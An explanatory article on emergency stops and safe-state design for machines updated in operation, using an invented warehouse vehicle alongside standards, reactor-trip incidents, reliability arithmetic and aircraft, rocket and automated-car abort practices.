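# Safe-stop and abort mechanisms for systems that can be updated in operation

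## What does it mean for a system to remain haltable?

A safe stop brings a machine, on command or automatically, to a condition in which it is unlikely to hurt anyone. The red emergency button on a factory machine is a familiar example. Trains, chemical plants, aircraft and automated cars have their own safe stops, and for some of them the safe condition is not a standstill. For a long time, apart from wear and repairs, a machine stayed the same for years after its maker checked it and delivered it. Makers now change a machine's behaviour after the sale by updating its software over a wireless connection. Where a neural network does the driving, the new behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions someone wrote line by line. A stop that worked before such a change may not work after it. Lawmakers have begun to raise the same concern about AI models that run in data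 centres, but the problem is easiest to see in a vehicle.

An invented warehouse vehicle with ordinary parts can serve as an example. It carries pallets of up to a tonne between racks and loading bays with nobody on board. *Industrial trucks* (2023), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) safety standard for such machines, uses the term "driverless industrial truck"; the trade also uses "automated guided vehicle" and "autonomous mobile robot". Cameras and a laser scanner feed a neural network, which computes a speed and a steering angle many times a second. A person can stop the vehicle with a button on its side or from a supervisor's console. The vehicle also has a pressure-sensitive bumper and a "virtual bumper", a scanner that sends a signal when something enters a zone around the vehicle. Either can set off a protective stop, the standard's name for a stop that a protective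 device starts. Every few weeks the maker retrains the network on recordings from its customers' warehouses and sends the new version to the whole fleet over the air.

### Three claims in one

Someone who says of this vehicle "we can stop it" is making three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

The command claim is that the stop takes effect whatever the network is doing. If the button cuts power to the drive motors through its own wiring, the network's output makes no difference. If the button sends a message to the computer that runs the network, the claim depends on that computer's software. In the worst arrangement, the stop request is one more input to the network, alongside the camera images, and the claim depends on the network's training. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once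 someone has given the command.

The time-and-distance claim is that the vehicle then reaches the intended state within a known time and a known distance. For a vehicle travelling at speed v, with a delay t between the command and the braking and a steady deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle needs 2.6 metres and 2.3 seconds to stop. At 2.5 metres per second it needs almost 3.9 metres, even though its brakes are unchanged. A heavier load or a wet floor can reduce the deceleration and lengthen the distance further. The European Union's regulation therefore requires self-propelled machinery to brake safely under all the "operating, load, speed, ground and gradient conditions allowed for".

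Any claim that a system remains haltable has limits. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) quotes the earlier, 2020 edition of *Industrial trucks*, which required a truck to stop before its rigid parts touched a stationary person but made an exception for a person who steps into the truck's path. No brake could meet the rule without that exception. The same edition let the detection zone change automatically with the truck's speed, direction and load size, so the stop depends on whatever sets the speed.

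The last claim, the safe-state claim, is that the vehicle's final condition is safe where it stops. A stopped vehicle is usually safe halfway along an empty aisle, but it may not be in front of a fire exit during an evacuation, or on a ramp with a raised load. For autonomous mobile machinery, the European regulation lets a remote supervisor stop or start the machine, or move it to "a safe position and a safe state", so it evidently provides for cases where stopping on the spot is not enough.

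A system is haltable if someone can bring it to a safe state on command, within a bounded time, whatever the rest of the system is doing.

All of this describes the vehicle on one day. To remain haltable, it must still meet all three conditions after every update, which is harder to show. A brake test in March is evidence about the March version. After an update in April, the maker needs either new evidence or a reason why the update could not have affected the stop. Such a reason is hard to give, because an update can affect the stop without changing the stop mechanism. A retrained network that drives a little faster lengthens the stopping distance, and one that chooses a new route may put the vehicle on the ramp when the command comes. An update can also damage the stop mechanism directly. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a proposal for managing upgrades to robots and similar machines,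 lists four classes of failure that may follow a careless upgrade. In one, the new version fails and the system can no longer return to the old version, fall back on something simpler or safely interrupt what it is doing.

### Safe is not the same as stopped

An emergency stop is a safety function, meaning that its failure would raise the risk of harm. Detecting a person in the vehicle's path is also a safety function, but finding the shortest route to the loading bay is not.

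The clearest definition of "safe state" comes from research on road vehicles. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". This definition does not require the system to be stationary, and whether a state is safe depends on what is around the system. A warehouse vehicle rolling at walking pace down an empty aisle is in a safe state, but a stationary one blocking the fire exit may not be.

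People confuse stopping a machine with making it safe because in many machines the two coincide. The safety-equipment maker Pilz, in *fault tolerance*, describes today's safety controls as designed so that the safe state is the one without power, which is right wherever cutting the power removes the danger. Pilz adds that a hard stop may create hazards of its own. The difference between stopped and safe is greater on a public road. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, recount earlier simulations of a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. On the assumptions of that work, the braking could count as unsafe. Stolte and colleagues point out that even the "minimal risk condition", the stable, stopped condition that an automated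 car seeks when it cannot continue, may carry more risk than a safe state allows.

The remaining terms describe what happens after a fault. Stolte and colleagues classify the outcomes by whether the system stays in a safe state, whether it keeps doing its job, and how well it does that job. Their example, a steering system in which one of two electric motors fails, is easy to adapt to the warehouse vehicle.

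| Term | After the fault | The vehicle with one failed steering motor |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | The function continues at full performance, in a safe state | The other motor supplies all the force needed, and the vehicle finishes its route |
| Fail-degraded | The function continues at reduced performance, in a safe state | The other motor is weaker, and the vehicle goes on slowly |
| Fail-safe | The function ceases, and the system goes to a defined condition that is safe | The vehicle brakes and stays where it is |
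| Fail-unsafe | The system cannot keep to a safe state | The vehicle swerves into a rack |

Designers choose fail-operational behaviour where stopping at once would be unsafe. Whether something counts as fail-safe or fail-operational also depends on where one draws the system boundary. A motor that turns freely after it fails is fail-safe, while the steering system around it may be fail-operational.

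"Fail-safe" is the loosest of these words in ordinary use. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as being able to reach or stay in a safe state when something fails. A note to an older entry, Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), adds that the safe conditions need to be defined for each application. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), part of its general standard for safety electronics, deliberately omits the concept. It was considered inappropriate for the full range of systems that the standard covers, though it might help where the ways of failing are well defined and complexity is fairly low. A large neural network is highly complex, and its ways of failing are not well defined.

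Each label in the table holds only for particular combinations of faults, and Stolte and colleagues stress that a single uncovered combination invalidates a label given to a whole system. An update can therefore invalidate such a label by introducing faults that nobody had listed. The vehicle also has to remain haltable when a retrained network steers badly, even though there may be no fault in the engineer's sense, since every part works as built.

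### What retraining changes

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a shift in driving software from layers of expert-written rules to networks trained on large amounts of human driving, and calls keeping such networks safe in operation a major challenge.

A neural network uses a long series of simple arithmetic steps to turn its input, here camera images and scanner readings, into an output. Its parameters are the numbers it multiplies by and adds in those steps, and there are often millions or billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time to reduce the error on a set of examples. Most parameters help compute the output for many different inputs, so an engineer can't edit what the system does at bay 12 in isolation. If f(x) is the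 network's output at input x and L is its error on a new training example, one training step of size η changes the parameters by −η∇L, where ∇ denotes the list of sensitivities to each parameter. The output at a quite different input x then shifts by roughly −η ∇f(x)·∇L. That product is zero only if its terms happen to cancel out, and ordinary training does nothing to make them cancel. The shift may be tiny, but it can still change which option the network chooses if it had scored "brake" and "carry on" almost equally.

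Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often such swaps happen. They trained networks to play Atari video games and compared each network before and after a single training step. The preferred action changed in about a tenth of all states. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many steps a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. The same mechanism applies to the warehouse vehicle, but the figure does not, because it comes from networks in the middle of trial-and-error learning. In a test with an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted label for the average image changed only about ten times over the entire training run.

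Robot arms are a closer example. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a large pretrained robot model on five physical tasks, one after another. Separate models, each trained on one task, had averaged 86.9 points out of 100. After its fifth task, the sequentially trained model averaged 31.4 across all five and scored zero on the second. When the researchers mixed stored demonstrations of the earlier tasks into each round of training, the average was 97.2.

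*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) mostly agrees with the earlier result, despite its title. In its simulations, large pretrained models forgot little when training included some old data. Without any, two such models' success rates on earlier tasks fell by 70 percentage points or more in one benchmark. So forgetting is avoidable for behaviours that the maker remembers to keep in the training data, but rare events, such as a person lying on the warehouse floor, are the easiest to leave out.

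A better average score does not show that an updated system remains haltable, because the new version can fail cases the old one got right. Researchers call such a case a "negative flip". Even confident correct answers can flip, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image classifiers. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted flips between successive releases of language models. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 121 and 296, depending on the model, and the newer versions failed 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu found no single warning sign that identified the flips across all tasks and models.

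These experiments measured skill at tasks, and none tested a stop. How far they apply to the warehouse vehicle depends on how much of its stop relies on the network. Changing the network's parameters cannot affect a button wired to the motors, but it could affect a stop that relies on the network to recognise a person in a camera image. This is one reason engineers put a simple, verified backup controller beside a learned one.

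### Four kinds of update

An update is any change to deployed software, model parameters or settings. Four kinds matter here, because they leave different things fixed.

A software release changes code, such as the program that passes the stop message to the brakes. Engineers can compare the old and new versions and read what changed.

When a model is retrained, the code may stay unchanged while nearly every parameter changes, and an engineer can learn very little from comparing two lists of a billion numbers. The parameters are at least frozen once the model is on the vehicle, so the vehicle runs the version the maker tested until the next update is delivered.

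Changing a setting, such as by lowering or raising a speed limit, shrinking a detection zone or redrawing a map, can affect how safely a system stops. In the calculation above, raising the top speed from 2 to 2.5 metres per second lengthens the stopping distance by half. These changes look like the mildest kind of update, and the warehouse manager often makes them without the maker knowing.

Learning that continues in use is another case. If the vehicle adjusts its own parameters each night from the day's driving, there is no release to test, and two vehicles that left the factory identical will gradually diverge.

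The European Union's regulation partly separates these cases. It requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, kept for five years. It forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or its operators make them, including changes made while the machine is learning. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also keep to a defined task and space.

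Updates to different components also combine, which multiplies the number of possible configurations. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) studies driver assistance in cars, with two updates to the cruise control and three to the lane keeping. Including the originals, there are three versions of the cruise control and four of the lane keeping, which gives twelve possible configurations, eleven of them new.

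### What it can mean to verify a stop

To verify a system is to establish that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. One line of the warehouse vehicle's specification might require it to stop within 2.6 metres of the command, from any speed up to 2 metres per second, with any load up to a tonne, on a dry and level floor. People may mean quite different activities by "verifying" such a line.

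One way to show that a vehicle meets its specification is proof. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the vehicle, including its speeds, delays and braking forces, and proves that the specification holds in every case the model covers. Another is testing, in which someone runs the real vehicle or a simulation of it in chosen cases and compares the results with the specification. The verification clause of ISO's standard for driverless trucks includes tests of stability and of detecting people. The third is inspection of the design. Without running the vehicle, an inspector follows the line on the wiring diagram from the red button to the motors to see whether it passes through the computer that runs the network.

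## How are dependable stops built into machines?

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850, sets the rules for emergency stops. The stop must be available at all times and in every operating mode, a single human action must be enough to start it, and it must override everything else the machine is doing. However, it must not disable other protective functions, such as those that release a trapped person or put out a fire.

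Another rule is that the person at the button should not have to think about the consequences before pressing it. A worker who sees the warehouse vehicle heading for a colleague has no time to consider whether hard braking will topple the load, so the designer must have dealt with that beforehand. Someone also has to decide how much each button stops. By default, a button stops the whole machine, but ISO allows a different "span of control" where, for example, stopping all linked machinery would create new hazards. People must then be able to tell at the button what it will stop, which matters in a warehouse with twenty vehicles.

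### From the button to the motors

While a machine runs, current flows through a contact inside its emergency stop button, and pressing the button breaks the circuit. The hand's pressure forces the contact apart, so even a contact that has welded shut should open. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, says that the button must latch if and only if the contact opens, however slowly someone presses it. Without this "trigger action", a half-pressed button could stop the machine and then release it a moment later, or stay down without stopping it.

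Once latched, the stop command stays in force until someone releases the button by hand, and until then no start command may have any effect on what the button has stopped. The warehouse vehicle's network can keep computing speeds and steering angles, but none of them will move the vehicle. Releasing the button must not start the machine; it only permits a restart, which takes a separate command. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the previous edition, introduced the requirements for manual reset and mechanical latching. The separate standard for latching buttons, IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), reached its second edition in February 2026.

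The stop category determines what the opened circuit does to the motors. *EN 60204-1* (2018), the European edition of the IEC's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories.

| Stop category | What happens | The warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes at once | Spring-loaded brakes clamp the wheels |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and power goes once it has stopped | The motors slow the vehicle smoothly, then lose power |
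| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and power stays on | The vehicle waits at a junction, ready to drive on |

An emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts the power at once, or category 1, which stops the machine under power and then disconnects it. The choice depends on a risk assessment. Cutting the power at once can be the worse choice. In Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, a trade magazine's collection of answers from equipment makers, Zachary Stank of Phoenix Contact gives the example of a heavy flywheel, which would keep spinning dangerously for a long time without power, so it is better to brake it before disconnecting it.

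Category 2 suits ordinary production stops. It is weaker in an emergency because the machine stands still only while a controller holds the motors in place, and a fault in that controller or a stray command can set the machine moving again. *EN 60204-1* therefore excludes category 2 from emergency stops, except where removing the power would itself add risk. The power may then stay on, provided that something monitors the standstill and removes the power if the machine moves. Trade guides often leave out this exception.

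Traditionally, the stop button removes power by releasing contactors, which are heavy relays in the motor's supply line. Many modern motor drives instead remove it with a function called "safe torque off", which electronically blocks the current that turns the motor while the rest of the drive stays on. Dan Zachacki of Mitsubishi Electric, also writing in Control Design, lists lower cost and a quicker restart among its benefits. The current international edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), includes requirements for it. The button must still be physical, since the standards do not accept one shown on a touchscreen. But it may now be connected to a drive with its own firmware, which the maker can update.

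### How far the vehicle travels

The vehicle described earlier needed 2.6 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. Quicker electronics and stronger brakes improve on that considerably. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared,

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 metres,

and the vehicle is stationary after 1.1 seconds.

The delay includes the time the signal takes to reach the safety circuit, the time the circuit takes to respond, and the time the brakes take to engage. At 2 metres per second, each extra tenth of a second adds 0.2 metres to the stopping distance. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 1 metre per second the whole stop takes only 0.35 metres.

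That calculation assumes the braking works. In a category 1 stop, the motor drive brakes the vehicle and a timer typically removes the power afterwards. If the timer runs for one second and the drive fails to brake at all, the vehicle covers 2.2 metres at full speed before the power goes and another metre while the spring-loaded brakes stop it, a total of 3.2 metres instead of 1.2. Some drives reduce this risk by monitoring deceleration as well as time, so that they can cut the power as soon as the vehicle fails to slow down. The detection zone of the virtual bumper has to cover the longest stopping distance that the designer considers credible, which may be more than 1.2 metres.

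### Why the button is only a complement

European law requires an emergency stop on almost every machine, but ISO classes it as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it in place of other safeguards. A likely reason is that a person may press the button too late or not at all. If a bystander takes 1.5 seconds to see the danger, decide and reach the button, the warehouse vehicle travels 3 metres before the button is pressed and another 1.2 metres before it stops. Often nobody will be near the button, or the only person near it will be the one in danger.

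Designers therefore first try to remove the hazard, for instance by making the vehicle slower or lighter. They then add guards and sensors that work automatically, such as the pressure-sensitive bumper. The emergency stop button is for the hazards that remain. It does not protect a technician who is cleaning the wheels, because ISO does not count an emergency stop as a way of preventing an unexpected start. The technician needs to isolate the power supply and lock it off.

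The button still has an advantage over every sensor because a person can use it against a danger nobody foresaw. A bumper reacts to contact and a scanner to an object in its zone, but a person can press the button because the vehicle is behaving oddly. A retrained network could realistically cause odd behaviour that no sensor was built to catch.

### Stops that need no command

Many dependable stops are built so that losing power stops the machine. Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip, a trip being an automatic shutdown. In the vehicle, for example, springs press the brakes against the wheels, and only an electromagnet holds them off. A flat battery, a cut cable or a loose plug therefore has the same effect as pressing the stop button. This design causes some needless stops, since a loose plug is rarely an emergency. *EN 60204-1* requires that the machine not start up by itself when the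 power returns if that could be dangerous.

A dead-man control applies the same idea to a person. The machine moves only while someone holds a handle or presses a pedal, and it stops if the person lets go, faints or falls. *EN 60204-1* calls the simple version a hold-to-run control. It also describes an enabling control, which must be active before a separate start command can work and which stops the machine when the operator releases it. A technician who drives the warehouse vehicle by hand to a repair bay might use one. Some presses have a two-hand version, in which the operator must press two buttons within half a second of each other and hold both, so that neither hand can be in the machine.

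If the supervisor's console is connected by radio, the stop command may not arrive when someone needs it. *EN 60204-1* requires a machine under wireless control to check its link continuously or at suitable intervals, and to stop automatically once the link has been lost for a time set by a risk assessment. If that time is one second, the vehicle may travel 2 metres before it begins to stop. Restoring the link must not restart the vehicle.

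A watchdog timer applies a similar check to a computer. It is a counter, preferably in separate hardware with its own clock, that runs down from perhaps 200 milliseconds. The control program has to restart the counter before it reaches zero. If the program crashes or gets stuck in a loop, the counter runs out and cuts the power to the motors. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle can travel up to 0.4 metres further before this happens. Better designs also cut the power if the restart comes too early, because a program stuck in a small loop may restart the counter thousands of times a second. But a watchdog can only detect that a program has stopped running properly, so it will not stop a network that steers the vehicle into a rack while still restarting the counter on time.

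### Reactors and process plants

A stop has to be automatic where a hazard develops faster than people can react, or where nobody is watching. A well-known example is the scram, the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When a measured value such as the water level in a steam generator crosses its limit, the protection system opens circuit breakers, which cut the current to the magnets. The rods then fall into the core and stop the chain reaction.

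The US design criteria for nuclear plants, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, set requirements for a reactor's protection system. It must start automatically, and no single failure may disable it. Operators must be able to test it one channel at a time while the reactor is running. If it loses power or is disconnected, it must fail into a safe state or another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable. The criteria also call for diversity, meaning parts that work on different principles, as far as practical.

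Another criterion separates protection from control. No single failure in the control system, which runs the reactor from day to day, may prevent the protection system from meeting its requirements. The warehouse vehicle's network is also a control system. If its laser scanner also serves the virtual bumper, dust on the scanner's window can leave both without reliable data, and the vehicle loses its protection just when the network has gone wrong. Full independence requires separate sensors, separate logic and a separate way of cutting the power.

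Chemical plants and oil installations use safety instrumented systems for the same purpose. A typical one has a pressure sensor on a vessel, a "logic solver" that compares the reading with a limit, and a valve in the feed pipe. If the pressure exceeds the limit, the logic solver cuts the current that holds the valve open, and a spring closes the valve. A separate controller regulates the pressure in normal operation. In *Fault tolerant, hot swappable subsea control architecture can improve reliability* (2013), Rick McLin of the equipment maker Rockwell Automation describes such systems as the final layer of protection.

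A single sensor can miss a real danger, or report a false one and shut the plant down unnecessarily. Adding sensors helps with one or both problems, depending on how many must agree before the system trips. A "two-out-of-three" system has three channels and trips when any two signal danger. It still works if one channel goes dead, and one false alarm does not stop the plant. McLin adds that technicians can replace a failed module while the process runs, which in his view often justifies the cost of tripling the hardware.

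In a simpler arrangement, a single channel constantly checks itself and shuts the process down when it finds a fault. This turns a dangerous failure into a needless stop, but only for faults its checks can find.

### When both breakers stick

Duplication protects against failures that happen separately. The Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey had two trip breakers in series, so that either one could shut it down by opening, but in February 1983 both failed to open.

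During start-up on 25 February, the water in a steam generator fell below its limit and the protection system sent a valid trip signal. According to *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the same day, both breakers stayed closed until the operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. Each breaker had an undervoltage device, which opens it when a holding voltage disappears, and a shunt coil, which opens it when a voltage is applied. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage devices, which had stuck. The manual signal worked because it also went to the shunt coils.

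The undervoltage device was de-energise-to-trip, meaning it was designed to act when it lost power, so a power cut alone would not have disabled it. But losing power does not free a jammed latch, and the coil that shut down the reactor needed power to work.

The same failure had happened three days earlier, on 22 February. The NRC later established that the operators had tripped the reactor by hand 3 seconds after the automatic signal, so the breakers opened almost on time. The staff did not realise that the automatic trip had failed, and they restarted the plant. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, the NRC fined the owners $850,000 for this, its largest fine up to then.

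NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear caused by improper maintenance. The manufacturer, Westinghouse, had recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication after one such breaker failed a routine test at another plant in December 1973, although its manual had cautioned against lubricating the breakers in the field. Single breakers had since stuck at several plants, including twice at Salem, but each time the other breaker had opened. Because the two breakers had the same design and the same neglected maintenance in the same plant, their chances of failing were not independent.

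To fix this, the NRC added diversity by requiring reactors of this type to send the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well. It also required plants to test the diverse trip features independently, because a breaker given a manual command can open through its shunt coil alone, even if its undervoltage device has failed.

### The arithmetic of dependability

Engineers usually measure the reliability of a rarely needed stop by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also interpret this as the average fraction of time between tests during which the safety function doesn't work. A stop may have failed months ago without anyone noticing, because it hasn't been needed since.

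GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* sorts failures by whether they are safe or dangerous and whether the system detects them itself. Dangerous undetected failures cause most of the problems because they stay hidden until the safety function is needed or until someone runs a proof test, which exercises the function to check that it still works.

Let λ be the rate of such failures and T the time between proof tests. At time t after a test, the probability that the channel has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. It rises in a nearly straight line from zero to λT, so its average is

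λT/2.

If a stop has a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours, its average probability of failing on demand is 0.0088, or about one demand in 114. It would be out of action for an average of 77 hours a year.

The IEC's general standard for safety electronics groups such figures into safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers probabilities between 0.1 and 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter, so 0.0088 falls just inside level 2. To earn a level, a system must also meet the standard's conditions on its design and on how its developers worked. The standard rates stops in frequent use by dangerous failures per hour instead. A virtual bumper that halts the vehicle thirty times a day, for example, cannot rely on a yearly test, because the vehicle would fail to stop for a person before the test found the fault. By this measure, a rate of 2 ×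 10⁻⁶ reaches only level 1.

With two channels, either can stop the machine. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is about (λt)². The average over the interval is (λT)²/3, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 86 times lower than with one channel.

Salem shows that this figure is too optimistic, because both channels can fail from the same cause. The standard correction, called the beta-factor model in Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, assumes that a fixed share β of failures hits all channels at once. For these common-cause failures, the pair behaves like a single channel with failure rate βλ, which contributes βλT/2. With β at 5%, that is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times the independent part. The total is 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, since the independent part shrinks slightly when it counts only 95% of each channel's failures. The second channel therefore makes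 the stop about 16 times less likely to fail, rather than 86 times.

The same method gives the figures for the common voting arrangements:

| Arrangement | Dead channels that disable the stop | False signals that cause a stop | Failure on demand, if independent | Failure on demand, with 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 | 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| One-out-of-two | 2 | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
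| Two-out-of-two | 1 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Two-out-of-three | 2 | 2 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

A two-out-of-three arrangement is slightly less reliable at stopping the machine than one-out-of-two, but it causes fewer needless shutdowns. Adding a third channel to one-out-of-two, so that any of the three can stop the machine, would cut the probability of all channels failing independently to about one in a million. The total probability of failure would barely fall below 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, because the same common cause can disable all three channels.

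So β matters a good deal, and it is hard to know. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its values for the petroleum industry on operating experience and pairs them with checklists for specific types of equipment. The 5% used here is only an illustration. Designers can lower β by using different technologies in the two channels or by routing their cables separately.

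More frequent testing also helps. After the Salem failures, the owner proposed testing each undervoltage coil every 31 days, according to *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, an NRC memorandum by Houston. Testing the single channel in the example every 31 days would reduce its probability of failure from 0.0088 to 0.0007.

That assumes the test finds everything. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), from an industry group called the 61508 Association, gives formulas that include "residual" failures, which an incomplete proof test leaves behind. If the yearly test finds 90% of the dangerous failures in the single channel and the other 10% stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the 90% contribute 0.0079 and the hidden 10% contribute 0.0088. The total of almost 0.017 drops the channel from level 2 to level 1, even though nobody has missed a test.

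### What the calculations take for granted

All these figures describe random hardware faults, such as stuck latches and welded contacts. The timing of any one fault is unpredictable, but across many identical parts faults occur at a fairly steady rate, λ. According to GlobalSpec, the simple formula also assumes perfect periodic testing and repair and very small failure rates.

A fault in a program is there from the day someone writes it, and it causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. Engineers call such faults systematic, and the arithmetic above does not apply to them. Software does not wear out, so a proof test finds no worn part to replace. Two identical computers running the same program on the same inputs will fail together, so the common-cause share is close to 100% and the second computer adds almost no protection against these faults. Adding a third computer and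 voting two-out-of-three does not help, because all three will produce the same wrong output.

Engineers deal with systematic faults partly through process: precise specifications, independent reviews, restrictions on how programmers write code, and tests that become more demanding as the integrity level rises. The American nuclear industry's guidance, from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), takes this approach to reactor safety systems and compares scores with benchmarks to check that the work was rigorous enough. Some engineers also estimate a failure probability for software by running very large numbers of test cases.

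Designers also keep the programs on the stopping path small and add a part that works on a different principle, as the NRC did with Salem's shunt coils. They keep complicated software, including any neural network, off the path. In the warehouse vehicle, the button and the bumper therefore act directly on the motor drives, whatever the network is computing.

The calculations also assume that the design stays fixed. The value of λ applies only to a particular model of contactor under particular conditions, so a replacement of another make needs its own value. Retraining the network does not change the 0.0088, but it may change the 1.2 metres, because the network chooses the speed. A designer can guard against this with "safely limited speed", one of the drive functions Control Design lists, which cuts the motor's power if the speed exceeds a set limit. With the limit at 2 metres per second,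 no retrained network can drive the vehicle faster than that for long.

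## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

When the control rods dropped at Salem, the chain reaction ended but the fuel went on producing heat, because radioactive atoms left over from fission keep decaying after a shutdown. This decay gives off roughly 6% of the reactor's full power at first, a little over 1% an hour later and about half a percent after a day. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded generators that should have powered the cooling, and the fuel in all three melted. A reactor's safe state therefore has to include cooling that works long after the shutdown.

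The safe state of a faulty hospital infusion pump depends on the drug it is delivering. If the drug is morphine, the pump should stop, because an overdose can stop the patient's breathing. If it is noradrenaline, a pump with the same fault should keep running, because the drug holds up the blood pressure of critically ill patients and wears off within minutes, so stopping it can kill them.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers make the essential functions fail-operational. The Boeing 777 has three main flight control computers, each with three different makes of processor. The pilots keep control of the aircraft if one computer fails or one make of processor has a design fault. This redundancy is far more expensive than a spring-loaded brake, and a mistake in the specification could still affect all three computers.

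### The right abort changes with the phase

Some machines can stop safely at one moment but not a few seconds later. Before every take-off, pilots calculate a decision speed, called V1, from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails below V1, they brake. If it fails above V1, they take off anyway, because the aircraft can climb on its remaining power but may not have room to stop.

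Suppose an airliner accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, takes 2 seconds to begin braking and then slows at 3 metres per second squared. If the crew abandon the take-off at speed v, the aircraft uses

v²/(2 × 2) + 2v + v²/(2 × 3)

metres of runway. At 70 metres per second that is 2,182 metres, which fits on a runway of 2,300 metres. Five seconds later the aircraft has reached 80 metres per second and would need 2,827 metres. It would leave the end of the runway at about 200 kilometres per hour, with nothing wrong with its brakes. The crew also depend on correct data. If someone enters too low a weight, the calculated V1 may be a speed from which the aircraft cannot stop.

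Automatic landings in fog have a similar threshold, the alert height, which is often 100 feet above the runway. If a redundant part of the landing system fails above that height, the crew climb away, but if it fails below, the remaining channels complete the landing. The system therefore has to be fail-operational only for the last few seconds of flight and the roll along the runway.

A rocket's computers can shut down its engines on the pad, up to the moment of release. After lift-off, the rocket can no longer stand still, so its "safe state" is one that protects people on the ground but destroys the rocket. If the rocket strays outside its planned limits, a flight termination system cuts the thrust or breaks the rocket apart with explosive charges, so that the wreckage falls where there are no people. If a crew is on board, the capsule has to get away first. Once the rocket is in orbit,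 breaking it up would only scatter debris.

Termination also has to happen in time. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the termination system fired its charges on command, but the vehicle did not break up until about 40 seconds later, which exceeded the time limit. SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight.

### How an automated car comes to a stop

An automated car can nearly always stop, but some stops are much safer than others. The car aims for a state called the minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution (BSI) vocabulary for automated vehicles, gives the purpose of this state as reducing the risk of a collision or other loss. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", but within five months BSI had weakened this to reducing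 the risk.

BSI adds that the right condition depends on where the car is and why it has to stop. A car on a fast road with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged front laser scanner might halt at once.

The drive to that condition is the minimal risk manoeuvre. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), known as ISO 23793-1, classifies these manoeuvres for light vehicles and describes them as a last countermeasure, for use only when the automated system cannot continue driving. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system may not return to normal driving by itself. The aim is to stop as safely as possible, even if that takes longer, and the car may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a lane.

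| Manoeuvre | What the car does | What must still work | Where the car ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop (type 1) | Slows down without following the lane | Brakes | Ahead of where it was, possibly outside its lane |
| In-lane stop (type 2) | Slows down and steers along the lane | Brakes, steering and some means of locating the lane | In a traffic lane |
| Road-shoulder stop | Leaves the traffic lane before stopping | All of these, plus a view of other traffic and of the shoulder | Out of the traffic |

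The first part of the standard gives detailed requirements and tests only for the two simplest types. A second part, on the road-shoulder stop, is still a draft.

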